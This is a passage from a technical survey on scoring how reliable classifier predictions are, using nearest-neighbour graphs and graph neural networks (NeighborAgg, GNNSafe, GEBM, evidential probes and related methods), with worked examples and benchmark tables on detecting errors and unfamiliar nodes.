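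### From examples to a graph

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. Photographs and table rows come without edges, so someone has to create them. The usual method makes each example a node and connects it to its K nearest neighbours, measured by the distance between feature vectors or between columns of measurements. Each edge has a weight that falls with distance. In the NeighborAgg tests, the graph networks use the weight e^(−d/T), where d is the distance and the constant T sets how quickly the weight falls.

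Each node also holds a list with one number per class. A training example's list has a 1 for its true class and a 0 for every other class, so a dog's list is (0, 1, 0) in the order cat, dog, fox. A new input has no known label, so its list is the classifier's softmax output. The photograph that the classifier labelled "cat" starts with (0.62, 0.30, 0.08).

A graph convolution replaces each node's list with a weighted average of that list and the neighbours' lists. Suppose the photograph's five nearest neighbours are one cat and four dogs, and T is 2. The photograph is at distance 0 from itself, so its own weight is 1.

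| Node | Distance | Weight | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The photograph | 0 | 1.000 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Dog | 2.0 | 0.368 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | 2.5 | 0.287 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat | 4.0 | 0.135 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 4.4 | 0.111 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | 5.0 | 0.082 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.04 |

The weights add up to 1.983, so the new value for "cat" is (0.62 + 0.135)/1.983 = 0.38. A detector could use this as the reliability score for the prediction "cat", which had an MSP of 0.62. With equal weights the value would drop further, to 0.27, because the distant dogs would count as much as the close ones.

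A graph convolutional network (GCN) then multiplies the averaged list by a matrix of learned weights and usually applies a simple nonlinear function, such as setting negative numbers to zero. Repeating the operation brings in the neighbours' neighbours, two hops away. Plain averaging helps only if nearby examples tend to share a class, a property called homophily.

### How NeighborAgg computes its score

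NeighborAgg finds the K nearest training examples in each class, instead of the K nearest overall, so a rare class contributes as many neighbours as a common one. It turns each distance into a similarity, e^(−d). Suppose K is 2 and the photograph's nearest neighbours are cats at distances 4.0 and 5.5, dogs at 2.0 and 2.5, and foxes at 7.0 and 7.5. The similarities are 0.018 and 0.004 for the cats, 0.135 and 0.082 for the dogs, and about 0.001 for each fox. These six numbers form a list h, and the classifier's three probabilities form a list p. The method combines them as

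t = softmax(W σ([W_h h, W_p p])).

For C classes, the matrix W_h turns the C × K similarities into C numbers, and W_p turns the C probabilities into C more. The square brackets join the two lists, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and W turns the joined list into one number per class. The softmax makes the entries of t add up to one. The reliability score is the entry of t for the class the classifier predicted, here "cat".

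The three matrices are trained on held-out labelled examples, the validation data. Training minimises −ln t for the true class, the usual loss for a classifier. NeighborAgg is therefore a second classifier, and its reliability score is the probability it assigns to the first classifier's answer.

Because t has an entry for every class, the method can also check recorded labels. The researchers applied it to 1.3 million questions from the website Quora that people had marked as sincere or insincere, and listed the 100 "insincere" questions with the lowest scores. They consider all 100 labels wrong. Many clearly are, such as the label on "What is the 3rd letter of the English alphabet?" But the list also includes "What is a stock market and how do I club seals effectively?", which seems correctly labelled, so the number of wrong labels is probably a little below 100.

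The researchers suggest K = 5 for tables and K = 10 for images. On one dataset they tried every K from 1 to 20, and performance improved at first, then levelled off. The matrices have C²(K + 3) weights. Ten classes and K = 10 give 1,300 weights, and the 10,000 validation images in the CIFAR-10 test are easily enough to fit them. A letter-recognition dataset with 26 classes and K = 5 needs about 5,400 weights but has only 2,000 validation examples. The 1,000 classes of ImageNet would need 13 million weights with K = 10, so the method would have to be simplified somewhat.

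The similarity formula also lacks the constant T from the graph above. At a distance of 20, e^(−d) is about two billionths, so the neighbours have almost no influence on the score unless the learned weights are extremely large. For tables, the researchers compute distances from the original columns, so rescaling the columns first could matter a lot.

NeighborAgg took 14 seconds to process 10,000 CIFAR-10 images when the neighbour search ran on a graphics card, and 46 seconds when it ran on an ordinary processor. A ResNet-18 took 47 seconds to classify the same images.

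### The link to graph convolution

*Birds of a Feather Trust Together* proves that NeighborAgg becomes a one-hop graph convolution if two of its matrices are fixed so that W_h averages the K similarities within each class and W_p leaves the probabilities unchanged. For the photograph, the averages are 0.011 for cat, 0.109 for dog and 0.001 for fox, so the joined list is (0.011, 0.109, 0.001, 0.62, 0.30, 0.08).

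The same list can be computed on a graph whose nodes each hold six numbers. A training cat has (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the photograph starts with (0, 0, 0, 0.62, 0.30, 0.08). The only edges connect the photograph to training examples, with weights of e^(−d)/K. Adding each neighbour's list, multiplied by its edge weight, to the photograph's own list gives the six numbers above. The final matrix W acts as the learned part of the convolution.

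This convolution keeps labels and probabilities in separate places, so the final matrix can weigh them differently. It also adds up the neighbours without dividing by their total weight, so when an input is far from every training example, the first three values in its list are near zero. The averaging in the earlier table loses that information.

Because W_h can vary, NeighborAgg can give the nearest dog more weight than the fifth nearest, or let nearby dogs lower the score for "fox". The theorem shows that NeighborAgg can compute everything this convolution can, but not that the extra freedom helps it find errors, since a more flexible model can also fit chance patterns in its validation data.

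In the matrices learned for Landsat, a dataset of satellite measurements, classes with low weights for the neighbours tended to have high weights for the classifier's own probability, with a correlation of −0.90. The researchers conclude that the two sources complement each other, but Landsat has only six classes, so the correlation is based on six pairs of numbers.

### Results for all three families

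The researchers compared NeighborAgg with scores from the classifier's output and from nearest neighbours. They split each tabular dataset into 40% for training the classifier, 10% for validation and 50% for testing. LetterRecognition has 20,000 capital letters described by 16 measurements, Landsat has 6,435 patches of six kinds of land, and CardDefault records whether 30,000 credit-card customers failed to pay. The table gives error AUROC in percent, averaged over five random seeds.

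| Dataset and classifier | Confidence (MSP) | MSP after temperature scaling | Trust Score | NeighborAgg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterRecognition, logistic regression | 85.3 | 84.7 | 95.8 | 99.1 |
| LetterRecognition, random forest | 93.9 | 94.6 | 91.0 | 96.5 |
| LetterRecognition, neural network | 90.7 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 95.0 |
| Landsat, logistic regression | 88.1 | 87.2 | 91.6 | 93.4 |
| Landsat, random forest | 90.3 | 89.3 | 88.5 | 91.2 |
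| Landsat, neural network | 84.4 | 87.1 | 88.1 | 91.8 |
| CardDefault, logistic regression | 65.2 | 65.2 | 61.6 | 67.6 |
| CardDefault, random forest | 68.9 | 68.7 | 59.7 | 69.3 |
| CardDefault, neural network | 69.0 | 68.5 | 60.2 | 69.7 |

NeighborAgg has the highest figure in every row. Its lead is larger in average precision for errors. For a random forest classifying letters, this was 72% for NeighborAgg, 51% for confidence and 39% for the Trust Score. For a neural network classifying letters, temperature scaling alone closed about 70% of the AUROC gap between plain confidence and NeighborAgg.

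Neighbours were of little use on CardDefault. The Trust Score stayed near 60% for all three classifiers, and NeighborAgg beat confidence by only 0.4 to 2.4 points. With logistic regression, ConfidNet scored 68.8%, higher than NeighborAgg. Customers with almost identical records probably often differ in whether they pay, so the nearest customer who defaulted is about as close as the nearest one who didn't. A learned method can give such neighbours little weight, whereas the Trust Score depends on them entirely.

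On images, NeighborAgg's advantage over the Trust Score almost disappears. The researchers used small convolutional networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), and a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10.

| Score | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (MSP) | 90.5 | 91.3 | 83.7 |
| ConfidNet | 92.1 | 90.8 | 86.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 75.9 | 59.9 | 55.7 |
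| Trust Score | 96.4 | 91.3 | 87.0 |
| NeighborAgg | 96.4 | 91.5 | 87.5 |
| Graph convolution, one hop | 91.4 | 90.3 | 84.1 |
| Graph convolution, two hops | 91.6 | 90.4 | 83.8 |
| Graph convolution, three hops | 91.8 | 90.4 | 82.7 |

The half-point lead on CIFAR-10 is smaller than the variation between runs, which was about one point. However, NeighborAgg's average precision for errors there was two points higher than the Trust Score's. The graph convolutions also learned from validation labels, but they did worse than the Trust Score on all three datasets and worse than plain confidence on the clothing dataset.

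### A better check or a better classifier

On letters, the Trust Score beat confidence by more than ten points when the classifier was logistic regression, but lost by three when it was a random forest. The letters and their neighbours were the same in both cases. Logistic regression can draw only straight boundaries between classes, which suit letter shapes badly, while a nearest-neighbour rule can follow boundaries of any shape. As with the Trust Score's early results, the large gain may only mean that a nearest-neighbour rule would have been the better classifier.

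In that case, replacing the classifier may be the better option. Suppose a logistic regression classifies 75 of 100 letters correctly. A neighbour rule corrects 23 of its 25 errors, repeats the other two, and misclassifies three letters that the regression got right. If every disagreement is flagged, a person has to review 26 letters, and two errors remain among the 74 accepted. Using the neighbour rule's answers directly leaves five errors without any review. A person who then checked only the rule's least certain answers might catch most of those five with far less work.

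The image classifiers also seem to have been weak. Mahalanobis distance ranked the CIFAR-10 errors nearly at random, so its average precision of 23% should be close to the error rate. The ResNet-50 was therefore probably wrong on about a fifth of the images, roughly three times as often as Gogulapati's network. On digits, confidence did much worse than in Corbière and colleagues' test of a small convolutional network, where confidence slightly beat the Trust Score.

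A developer can test this explanation by treating the class with the largest entry in t as a prediction and measuring its accuracy. If it is more accurate than the original classifier, the developer should consider using it instead, and then check whether neighbours still improve on the new classifier's own confidence. The tables in *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* report rankings without the accuracy of either classifier, so a reader can't make this comparison from them. If the original classifier can't be replaced because it belongs to a supplier or has regulatory approval, a check that amounts to a better classifier is still useful.

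NeighborAgg also has a data advantage over confidence and the Trust Score, because it learns from the validation labels and they do not. The CIFAR-10 test used 10,000 of these labels, a fifth of the usual training set, and adding those examples to the classifier's training data might have prevented some of its errors. The researchers partly control for this with a version of NeighborAgg that uses the same labels but only the classifier's probabilities. The full method beat this version on nearly all of seven tabular datasets, so the neighbours helped beyond what the labels provided. But on Adult, a dataset about incomes, probabilities alone did better than neighbours alone.

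Comparisons of this kind are important because learned corrections can help even without neighbours. Tomeh and Attali (2026), in *Local Evidence and Geometric Readout Repair in Trained GNNs*, tested corrections to trained graph networks on eight datasets. Average accuracy rose from 62.6% to 65.3% when the correction could use information from neighbouring nodes. A correction with the same number of weights but no access to neighbours achieved about three-quarters of that gain, reaching 64.6%.

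### Why more hops can blur classes

Averaging over more hops includes more examples, which reduces the influence of any single wrong label. But it also mixes the classes, which researchers call over-smoothing. Suppose the classes are cats and dogs, and every average takes 80% of its weight from examples of the same class and 20% from the other. If cats start with a value of 1 for "cat" and dogs with 0, the values are 0.80 and 0.20 after one step, 0.68 and 0.32 after two, and 0.61 and 0.39 after three. Each step shrinks the gap to 60% of its previous size, so less than 1% of the original gap remains after ten steps.

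Smaller gaps between scores make it easier for chance differences to reverse the order of two inputs, though they do not harm a ranking by themselves. Inputs near a boundary are affected first, because many of their neighbours two or three hops away belong to the other class. The classifier makes many of its errors on these inputs.

The NeighborAgg paper cites over-smoothing to explain why one hop is enough, but the evidence for this is modest. Error AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell by 1.4 points from one hop to three, but each figure varied by about 1.5 points between runs. On digits it rose by 0.4 points. Additional hops clearly brought no large benefit, which is reason enough to avoid the extra computation.

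### Doubts about graphs made from tables

A nearest-neighbour graph contains no information beyond the data it was built from. In *On Class Distributions Induced by Nearest Neighbor Graphs for Node Classification*, Errica (2023) examines when such a graph can still help a network classify the rows of a table. The analysis uses a simple convolution that replaces each row's measurements with the average of its k nearest neighbours' measurements.

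Errica models a row's k neighbours as random points scattered around it with variance σ². Their average is the row's original position plus noise with variance σ²/k. Averaging therefore leaves the centre of each class in place but spreads the class out, so it overlaps more with the others. Suppose cats centre on 0 and dogs on 3 along one measurement, both with a standard deviation of 1. If σ is 0.5 and k is 5, averaging raises the standard deviation to 1.02, and the distance between the centres drops from 3.00 to 2.93 standard deviations. A larger k averages away more of the noise but brings in more distant neighbours, which increases σ.

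Errica searched by computer for exceptions, class distributions that averaging would make easier to separate, and found none for any k up to 500. This supports a conjecture but does not prove it. The model also assumes that a row's neighbours lie evenly around it. A row at the edge of a class has more neighbours on the side towards the centre, so averaging would pull it inwards and could make the class more compact.

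The experiments agree with the theory. Errica compared an ordinary neural network with three graph networks on 11 datasets, and none of the graph networks was significantly better on any of them. The simple averaging network matched the ordinary one on every dataset. A GCN was sometimes much worse. It predicted the stability of an electrical grid with 83.1% accuracy, compared with 95.6% for the ordinary network. These results apply when every training row has a label. Earlier work found that nearest-neighbour graphs help when only a few rows do.

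Errica's main argument does not apply to NeighborAgg, which passes on the neighbours' labels, whereas Errica's networks average the neighbours' measurements. A trained classifier no longer has the individual labels, so looking them up can recover details that it failed to learn. The analysis is still a reason to be wary of gains from graph networks on tabular data, and to compare every such network with one that ignores the graph. Errica also points to recent findings that classification does not require homophily, as long as different classes have different kinds of neighbours. If foxes usually appear among dogs and dogs among cats, the neighbours still identify the class. NeighborAgg could learn such a pattern, but a simple count of matching labels would flag correct answers as errors.

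### Smoothing predictions during training

A graph can also help train a classifier. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (Horowitz and Gal, 2026) proposes NeSCal, which connects each training example to its ten nearest neighbours in feature space partway through training. From then on, the training loss penalizes different softmax outputs for connected examples. The graph is not used after training, so predictions take no longer than usual. NeSCal is not a post-hoc method, since it changes the classifier, but its theory helps to explain when averaging neighbours can improve confidence scores.

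Suppose two neighbouring predictions have confidences of 0.95 and 0.75, and each has an 80% chance of being right. Averaging gives both a confidence of 0.85, and the sum of their squared errors drops from 0.025 to 0.005. If the real chances were 95% and 75%, averaging would raise the sum from 0 to 0.02 and replace a correct ranking with a tie. If both confidences were 0.95 and both chances 80%, averaging would leave the confidences unchanged.

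Horowitz and Gal prove the general rule for two neighbours with the same predicted class. With a for the real chance of being right and e for confidence minus a, averaging reduces the expected squared error exactly when

(a₁ − a₂)² < the average of (e₁ − e₂)² over repeated training runs.

Smoothing therefore removes errors that differ between neighbours but leaves any overconfidence they share. For example, if a classifier labels a whole group of fluffy dogs "cat" with equal confidence, smoothing doesn't lower that confidence.

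NeSCal improved both error AUROC and AURC on all five tested combinations of image dataset and network. For a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, error AUROC rose from 87.7% to 88.3%, and AURC, multiplied by 1,000, fell from 61.3 to 54.8. Accuracy also rose in most of the tests, so fewer errors, as well as a better ranking, probably contributed to the drop in AURC.

Random edges gave worse probability estimates in all three comparisons, so the choice of neighbours mattered. Horowitz and Gal measured the average of −ln p, where p is the probability assigned to the true class, which penalises confident mistakes. This score improved by 9% to 12% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but by about 1% or less on three tabular datasets. They suggest that the shallow networks used for tables have less room to adjust their features. The small gains on tabular data also fit Errica's doubts about such graphs.

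### Graphs of the network's own activations

The nodes of a graph can also be the units inside the network. *Topological Uncertainty* (Lacombe, Ike and colleagues, 2021) builds one graph for each pair of successive layers, with an edge from every unit in the first layer to every unit in the second. Each edge's weight is the absolute value of the product of the first unit's output and the connection's strength. The connections are fixed after training, but the outputs depend on the input, so every photograph produces a different set of edge weights.

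The method keeps only a maximum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all the units without loops and has the largest total weight. It then sorts the weights in the tree. Suppose two units with outputs of 2 and 1 feed two others. The connection strengths are 0.5 and 0.1 from the first unit and 0.3 and 0.8 from the second. Multiplying each strength by the unit's output gives edge weights of 1.0, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8. The tree contains the edges with weights 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3.

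Lacombe and colleagues compare this list with the average list for training examples that the network assigned to the same class. If the average for "cat" is 1.2, 0.6 and 0.3, the distance is the square root of (0.2² + 0.2² + 0²)/3, or 0.16. Topological Uncertainty is the average of these distances over the layers, and a high value means the input activates the network in an unusual way. Sorting discards which units the values came from, so two inputs that activate different units to the same degree can have the same list.

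Topological Uncertainty was tested on unfamiliar and damaged inputs. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, it distinguished CIFAR-10 images from handwritten digits with an AUROC of 94.7%, compared with 58.3% for confidence. For house numbers, the figures were 65.8% and 27.6%. An AUROC below 50% means that the network was generally more confident on the unfamiliar images, so confidence was an unusually weak baseline here. When the researchers switched random pixels in pictures of digits in another test, accuracy fell sharply and Topological Uncertainty rose, but average confidence stayed close to 1.

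None of these experiments tests how well the scores rank a classifier's errors on ordinary inputs, and the distances in CANARY's tests show that a measure of unfamiliarity can be bad at this. Lacombe and colleagues suggest recording the distribution of scores for each day's inputs and looking for sudden changes, which suits the method better than flagging single predictions. *NeuroTrace* (2026) also represents a network's processing of an input as a graph, but trains a graph neural network on these graphs to detect adversarial inputs.

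## Flagging errors when the data already form a graph

Some data already include links between items, so nobody has to build a graph from distances. In CoraML, a standard test set, the nodes are 2,995 machine-learning papers, the links are citations, and the classes are seven research topics. Each paper's features record which of 2,879 words it contains. On CoraML, node classification means predicting the topic of every unlabelled paper from the words, the links and the topics of a few labelled papers, usually with a graph neural network.

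### What a neighbour reveals about an error

About 79% of CoraML's links join papers on the same topic, so a neighbour's topic is strong evidence for or against a prediction. Suppose a classifier that ignores the links classifies 80% of the papers correctly, and we look up the true topic of one paper that a classified paper cites. That topic differs from the predicted one 21% of the time when the prediction is correct, and 96.5% of the time when it is wrong, if links between topics are spread evenly over the other six. A mismatch therefore raises the chance of an error from 20% to 53%, and a match lowers it to about 1%.

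A graph neural network already uses a node's neighbours to classify it, so its remaining errors tend to be those where the neighbours led to the wrong prediction, and checking the neighbours' labels is less useful for finding them. Most neighbours also have no known label. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evidential Uncertainty Probes for Graph Neural Networks*, trained their CoraML networks on only 140 labelled papers, 20 per topic. Reliability scores for graphs therefore rely mostly on the network's outputs for neighbouring nodes.

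Those outputs can still be informative, because errors tend to occur together. A graph network computes nearly the same averaged features for two papers that cite each other and share most of their other citations. If it puts one in the wrong topic, it will often misclassify the other too. A low confidence score for one is therefore a reason to doubt both, but if the network is confidently wrong about both, each high score makes the other prediction look correct.

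### Confidence that already contains the neighbours

A two-layer graph network uses the words of papers up to two links away, so a paper's MSP also depends on its neighbours. Spreading the scores over two more links extends the reach to four, but dilutes each paper's own score.

Research on graphs usually divides uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data, such as a paper that fits two topics, and researchers measure it with MSP or entropy. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, such as when a paper belongs to a topic absent from training, and researchers usually measure it with energy, distance from the training data, or learned evidence. The methods that spread scores over a graph mostly target epistemic uncertainty.

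### Spreading energy along the links

GNNSafe, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes the logits of a trained graph network and computes each node's energy, which is low when the logits are large. It then repeatedly replaces each energy with a mixture:

new energy = γ × own energy + (1 − γ) × average energy of the neighbours.

The result is one smoothed energy per node, and high values are suspicious. Yu and colleagues ran two steps with γ = 0.2. If a doubtful paper has an energy of −2.5 and its neighbours average −6, the first step gives 0.2 × (−2.5) + 0.8 × (−6) = −5.3. The paper then looks almost as safe as its neighbours. After two steps, only 4% of the weight comes directly from the paper's own energy, while 64% comes from two-link paths, some of which lead back to it.

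This works well for unfamiliar nodes that arrive in groups, because papers on a new topic tend to cite one another, so their high energies reinforce each other. It is poor at catching a single misclassified paper among correctly classified ones.

Energy also has no lower limit, so one extreme neighbour can dominate the average. Yang, Liang and colleagues identify this weakness of GNNSafe in *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs*. If a paper with an energy of −2 has neighbours at −3, −3 and −30, one step lowers its energy to −10. An extreme neighbour has less effect on an average of MSPs, because no MSP can exceed 1.

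### Energy at three scales

*Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* (Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and Günnemann, 2024) introduces GEBM, which combines three energies. GEBM first runs the trained network with all links removed, so that each node's logits depend only on its own features. The independent energy is the ordinary energy of those logits. GEBM averages these energies over the links to get the group energy. To get the local energy, it averages the logits of each class over the links before computing the energy.

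The order matters when neighbours' predictions differ. In an example with two linked papers and two topics, each paper has a logit of 4 for its predicted topic and 0 for the other, and one averaging step gives each paper half the weight.

| Energy of the first paper | Both favour the same topic | They favour different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | −4.02 | −4.02 |
| Group | −4.02 | −4.02 |
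| Local | −4.02 | −2.69 |

When the papers disagree, averaging the logits gives 2 for each topic, and the local energy rises. Group energy stays the same because both papers are equally confident, whatever they are confident about. Disagreement between linked papers is a plausible sign of error, so local energy looks like the most useful of the three for misclassification. GEBM adds all three together, however, which weakens that signal. (Its derivation uses a soft maximum, but a plain sum worked better in practice.)

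Far from the training data, a network's logits can grow without limit, so energy can give nonsense inputs very high confidence. GEBM also corrects this flaw. Before combining the energies, it adds a penalty that grows as a node's feature vector moves away from those of the training nodes in each class. Fuchsgruber and colleagues prove that with this penalty, confidence falls to zero for inputs far enough away. GEBM needs no further training of the network, and fitting and running it took less than a second.

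### Evidential probes on a frozen network

Yu and colleagues attach a small trainable network, the Evidential Probing Network (EPN), to a graph network that stays frozen. The probe takes a node's feature vector and outputs one number, the total evidence e, which is zero or more. EPN combines it with the frozen network's probabilities p for C classes:

α = (C + e) × p.

The list α defines a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how uncertain the class probabilities themselves are. The epistemic score, called vacuity, is C/(C + e). For three classes with probabilities of 0.62, 0.30 and 0.08, evidence of 27 gives an α of (18.6, 9.0, 2.4) and a vacuity of 0.10. With no evidence, α is (1.86, 0.90, 0.24) and the vacuity is 1.

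For misclassification, EPN uses the largest expected probability, the largest entry of α divided by the sum of the entries. That is 0.62 in both cases, because the evidence cancels in the division. By this formula, EPN ranks errors exactly as the frozen network's MSP does. The ranking can change, however, because EPN also smooths α over the links, and Yu and colleagues add a small constant to α when they compute the score.

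The main training loss also does little to teach the probe to recognise errors. Yu and colleagues prove that the loss keeps falling as the evidence grows, for any fixed probability of the true class. It therefore favours high evidence even for training nodes that the frozen network misclassifies. Yu and colleagues use this result to show that a probe trained only on this loss can assign the same unlimited evidence to familiar and unfamiliar nodes.

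EPN-reg adds two terms to the loss to prevent this. One ties the probe's hidden layer to α. The other penalises each node by

(100 − e)² + ((1 − MSP)/MSP) × e²

when e is between 0 and 100. Setting the derivative to zero gives e = 100 × MSP, so taken alone, this term trains the probe to reproduce the network's own confidence. It can still help with unfamiliar nodes, because the probe learns a smooth function of the features, but it adds no independent information about errors.

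### Results on unfamiliar nodes

Fuchsgruber and colleagues tested GEBM on CoraML with seven kinds of unfamiliar node. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for distinguishing four of these kinds from familiar nodes. All four scores come from ordinary graph convolutional networks (GCNs) with the same architecture and training.

| Unfamiliar nodes | Softmax entropy | Energy | GNNSafe | GEBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
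| Papers on topics left out of training | 89.7 | 89.9 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| Papers whose words are replaced by coin flips | 59.9 | 58.6 | 53.4 | 94.5 |
| Papers whose features are replaced by bell-curve noise | 31.7 | 25.7 | 35.3 | 86.4 |
| The half of papers with the lowest share of same-topic links | 71.3 | 71.2 | 73.1 | 76.7 |

GNNSafe helps with new topics, whose papers are likely to be linked, but hurts with coin-flip words, which affect randomly chosen papers. GEBM's largest gains in the table are on the two kinds of artificial noise. New topics are a more realistic danger, and on those GEBM beats entropy by only two points.

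EPN-reg had the best average rank, 3.8, in Yu and colleagues' own comparison of 14 methods on eight datasets, with different sets of classes left out. GNNSafe averaged 6.0, the plain probe 9.2 and MSP 9.7. On OGBN-Arxiv, a graph of 169,343 computer-science papers, the two extra loss terms together raised the AUROC by about 17 points.

### Results on misclassified nodes

The methods rank differently when the task is to find errors. In the same comparison, MSP's average rank improved from 9.7 to 5.4, while GNNSafe's worsened from 6.0 to 11.8. The table gives error AUROC in percent for scores computed from the same GCN, so all scores in a row are tested on the same errors.

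| Dataset | Accuracy | MSP | Energy | GNNSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoraML (papers) | 80.0 | 82.3 | 78.5 | 80.2 |
| CiteSeer (papers) | 83.3 | 84.3 | 81.9 | 84.9 |
| PubMed (papers) | 78.3 | 74.3 | 67.8 | 69.0 |
| Amazon Photos (products) | 91.0 | 85.7 | 76.0 | 74.2 |
| Amazon Computers (products) | 80.6 | 77.5 | 65.3 | 73.2 |
| Coauthor CS (researchers) | 91.9 | 88.1 | 75.9 | 74.5 |
| Coauthor Physics (researchers) | 92.8 | 88.7 | 83.1 | 84.2 |
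| OGBN-Arxiv (papers) | 72.3 | 77.6 | 68.9 | 60.9 |

MSP beats GNNSafe on seven of the eight datasets and averages 82.3%, compared with GNNSafe's 75.1%. The exception is CiteSeer, where GNNSafe leads by half a point, less than the variation between runs. CiteSeer is also the most homophilic of these graphs in the GEBM paper's statistics, with 95% of its links joining papers of the same class.

GNNSafe's poor results come partly from smoothing and partly from the score it smooths, energy, which was weaker than MSP on every dataset. Compared with plain energy, smoothing improved the ranking on five datasets, by up to 8 points on Amazon Computers, and worsened it on three, by up to 8 points on OGBN-Arxiv. A fairer test of the graph's value would smooth MSP over the links and compare the result with plain MSP.

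The GEBM paper by Fuchsgruber and colleagues likewise reports that softmax entropy and other aleatoric scores detect misclassifications better than epistemic ones, and that GEBM is competitive only with other epistemic scores. Another simple baseline, MSP, beat entropy on all eight of Yu and colleagues' datasets, by 1.0 to 4.3 points.

EPN had the best average rank for detecting errors, 3.0, but its lead over MSP is hard to interpret. A probe on a frozen network should leave accuracy unchanged, yet on CoraML the EPN row shows 83.2% accuracy, compared with 80.0% for the ordinary network. Either the two rows use different trained networks or the smoothing changes some predictions, and in both cases the two methods are tested on different sets of errors. On OGBN-Arxiv, EPN had both lower accuracy and a lower error AUROC than the ordinary network with MSP. Yu and colleagues describe the differences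 between methods on this task as minimal.

The tables also contain an extreme example of a bad system with a high AUROC. On Amazon Photos, an evidential network trained from scratch, with its evidence spread over the graph, reached an error AUROC of 90.5%, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network with MSP. But it classified only 67.5% of the products correctly, while the ordinary network classified 91.0% correctly. By the formula for AUGRC, which counts accepted errors, the evidential network scores about 0.074, more than four times worse than the ordinary network's score of about 0.016.

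### Why confidence looks weaker on graphs

Dang and colleagues (2024) found that confidence-based methods for picking out likely errors were less effective on graph networks than on other deep networks (*Towards Exploring the Limitations of Test Selection Techniques on Graph Neural Networks*). This doesn't contradict the table above, because a score can work less well on graphs than on images and still beat the other scores available for graphs.

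The choice of measure may account for some of the difference. Studies of test selection commonly count the errors found within a fixed labelling budget, and that count depends on the error rate. Labelling 100 of 1,000 nodes can reveal at most half of the errors if the network misclassifies 200 nodes, but could reveal all of them if it misclassifies 50. Dang and colleagues also included tasks that classify whole graphs, such as molecules, where each example is a separate graph and a node's neighbours play a different role.

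Some of the gap remains when the measure and the error rate are similar. Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-100 network was wrong on about 21% of its images, and MSP had an error AUROC of 87%. The GCNs for CoraML, PubMed and Amazon Computers were wrong on 19% to 22% of their nodes, but MSP had an AUROC of only 74% to 82%. Scarce labels could be one cause, since the PubMed network was trained on 60 labelled papers, but the OGBN-Arxiv network was trained on 91,445 and its MSP AUROC was still only 77.6%. Many computer-science papers fit more than one of that dataset's 40 subject areas, so some of the network's errors could not be predicted from any score.

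### When linked nodes differ in class

All this smoothing assumes homophily. In a heterophilic graph, linked nodes usually belong to different classes. In the Roman Empire dataset, for example, nodes are the words of a Wikipedia article, links join words that are adjacent or grammatically connected, and classes are grammatical roles. An adjective is often next to a noun, so a difference in class between neighbours doesn't indicate a mistake.

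Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Heterophilic Graphs Through the Lens of Information Theory*, examine how much each layer of a graph network can reveal about a node's class. In an ordinary network, a layer can only lose information that the previous layer held. In a graph network, each layer also receives information from nodes one link further away:

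information in the next layer = information in this layer − loss + gain from the wider neighbourhood.

The loss can even be negative, because neighbours may retain information that a node has lost and pass it back later. The gain is small in a homophilic graph, where distant neighbours mostly repeat information from closer ones. In a heterophilic graph, each layer may contain different information, and a score that uses only the last layer would miss what the earlier layers contain.

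Their method, JLDE, therefore joins a node's feature vectors from all layers into one vector and measures its distance to the vectors of the nearest training nodes, without spreading anything over the graph. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for detecting nodes from classes left out of training, using GCNs modified to work well on heterophilic graphs. Amazon Ratings, the other heterophilic graph, has products as nodes and levels of customer rating as classes.

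| Score | Roman Empire | Amazon Ratings | CoraML (homophilic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 73.3 | 48.8 | 76.9 |
| Energy | 72.5 | 48.9 | 76.0 |
| GNNSafe | 64.8 | 48.0 | 80.7 |
| GEBM | 53.6 | 49.9 | 81.4 |
| JLDE | 76.9 | 61.2 | 80.8 |

Spreading energy over the links raised the AUROC by almost 5 points on CoraML but lowered it by almost 8 on Roman Empire. On the heterophilic graphs, joining the layers into one vector worked better than measuring a distance in each layer and averaging the results.

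JLDE's advantage does not extend to misclassification detection, where it performed about as well as the other epistemic scores and aleatoric scores were again better. Its distance ignores both the predicted class and the training labels. A version that used both, as the Trust Score does, would be a more natural way to flag errors on such graphs.

### Rejecting nodes and correcting labels

*Node Classification With Reject Option* (2024) describes two ways to train a graph network to abstain. The first fixes the coverage, such as 80% of nodes, and trains the network to make few errors on the nodes it accepts. The second sets a penalty for rejecting a node. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.3 for a rejection, the ideal rule accepts a prediction only when its chance of being wrong is below 0.3. A developer with a trained network can apply either rule to its MSP, although the penalty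 rule needs calibrated probabilities.

Rejecting a node is more complicated than rejecting a separate photograph, because the node stays in the graph and its features still influence the predictions for its neighbours. If someone flags a paper because its text is corrupted, it makes sense to remove the paper's links and classify its neighbours again. Once a reviewer has established a flagged paper's true topic, that topic is also evidence about the papers linked to it, so reviewing flags one at a time and updating the scores after each review may catch more errors than working through a fixed list.

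GraphCleaner, which Li, Xiong and Hooi introduced in 2023, uses neighbours to find wrong labels in a dataset instead of wrong predictions. It first estimates which classes people tend to confuse, then changes some correct labels in the same pattern to create artificial mistakes. It trains a small detector to recognise these mistakes from the recorded labels and the classifier's predictions for each node and its neighbours. The detector outputs the probability that a recorded label is wrong.

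That output can't be used directly as a reliability score for a new node, because one of the detector's main clues is a conflict between the recorded label and the prediction, and a new node has no recorded label. GraphCleaner is more useful for checking the labels before they are used to measure how well a method flags errors. Its developers estimate that at least 7% of PubMed's labels are wrong or ambiguous. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the GCN's predictions differed from about 22% of PubMed's labels, so a substantial share of its apparent errors may be correct predictions.

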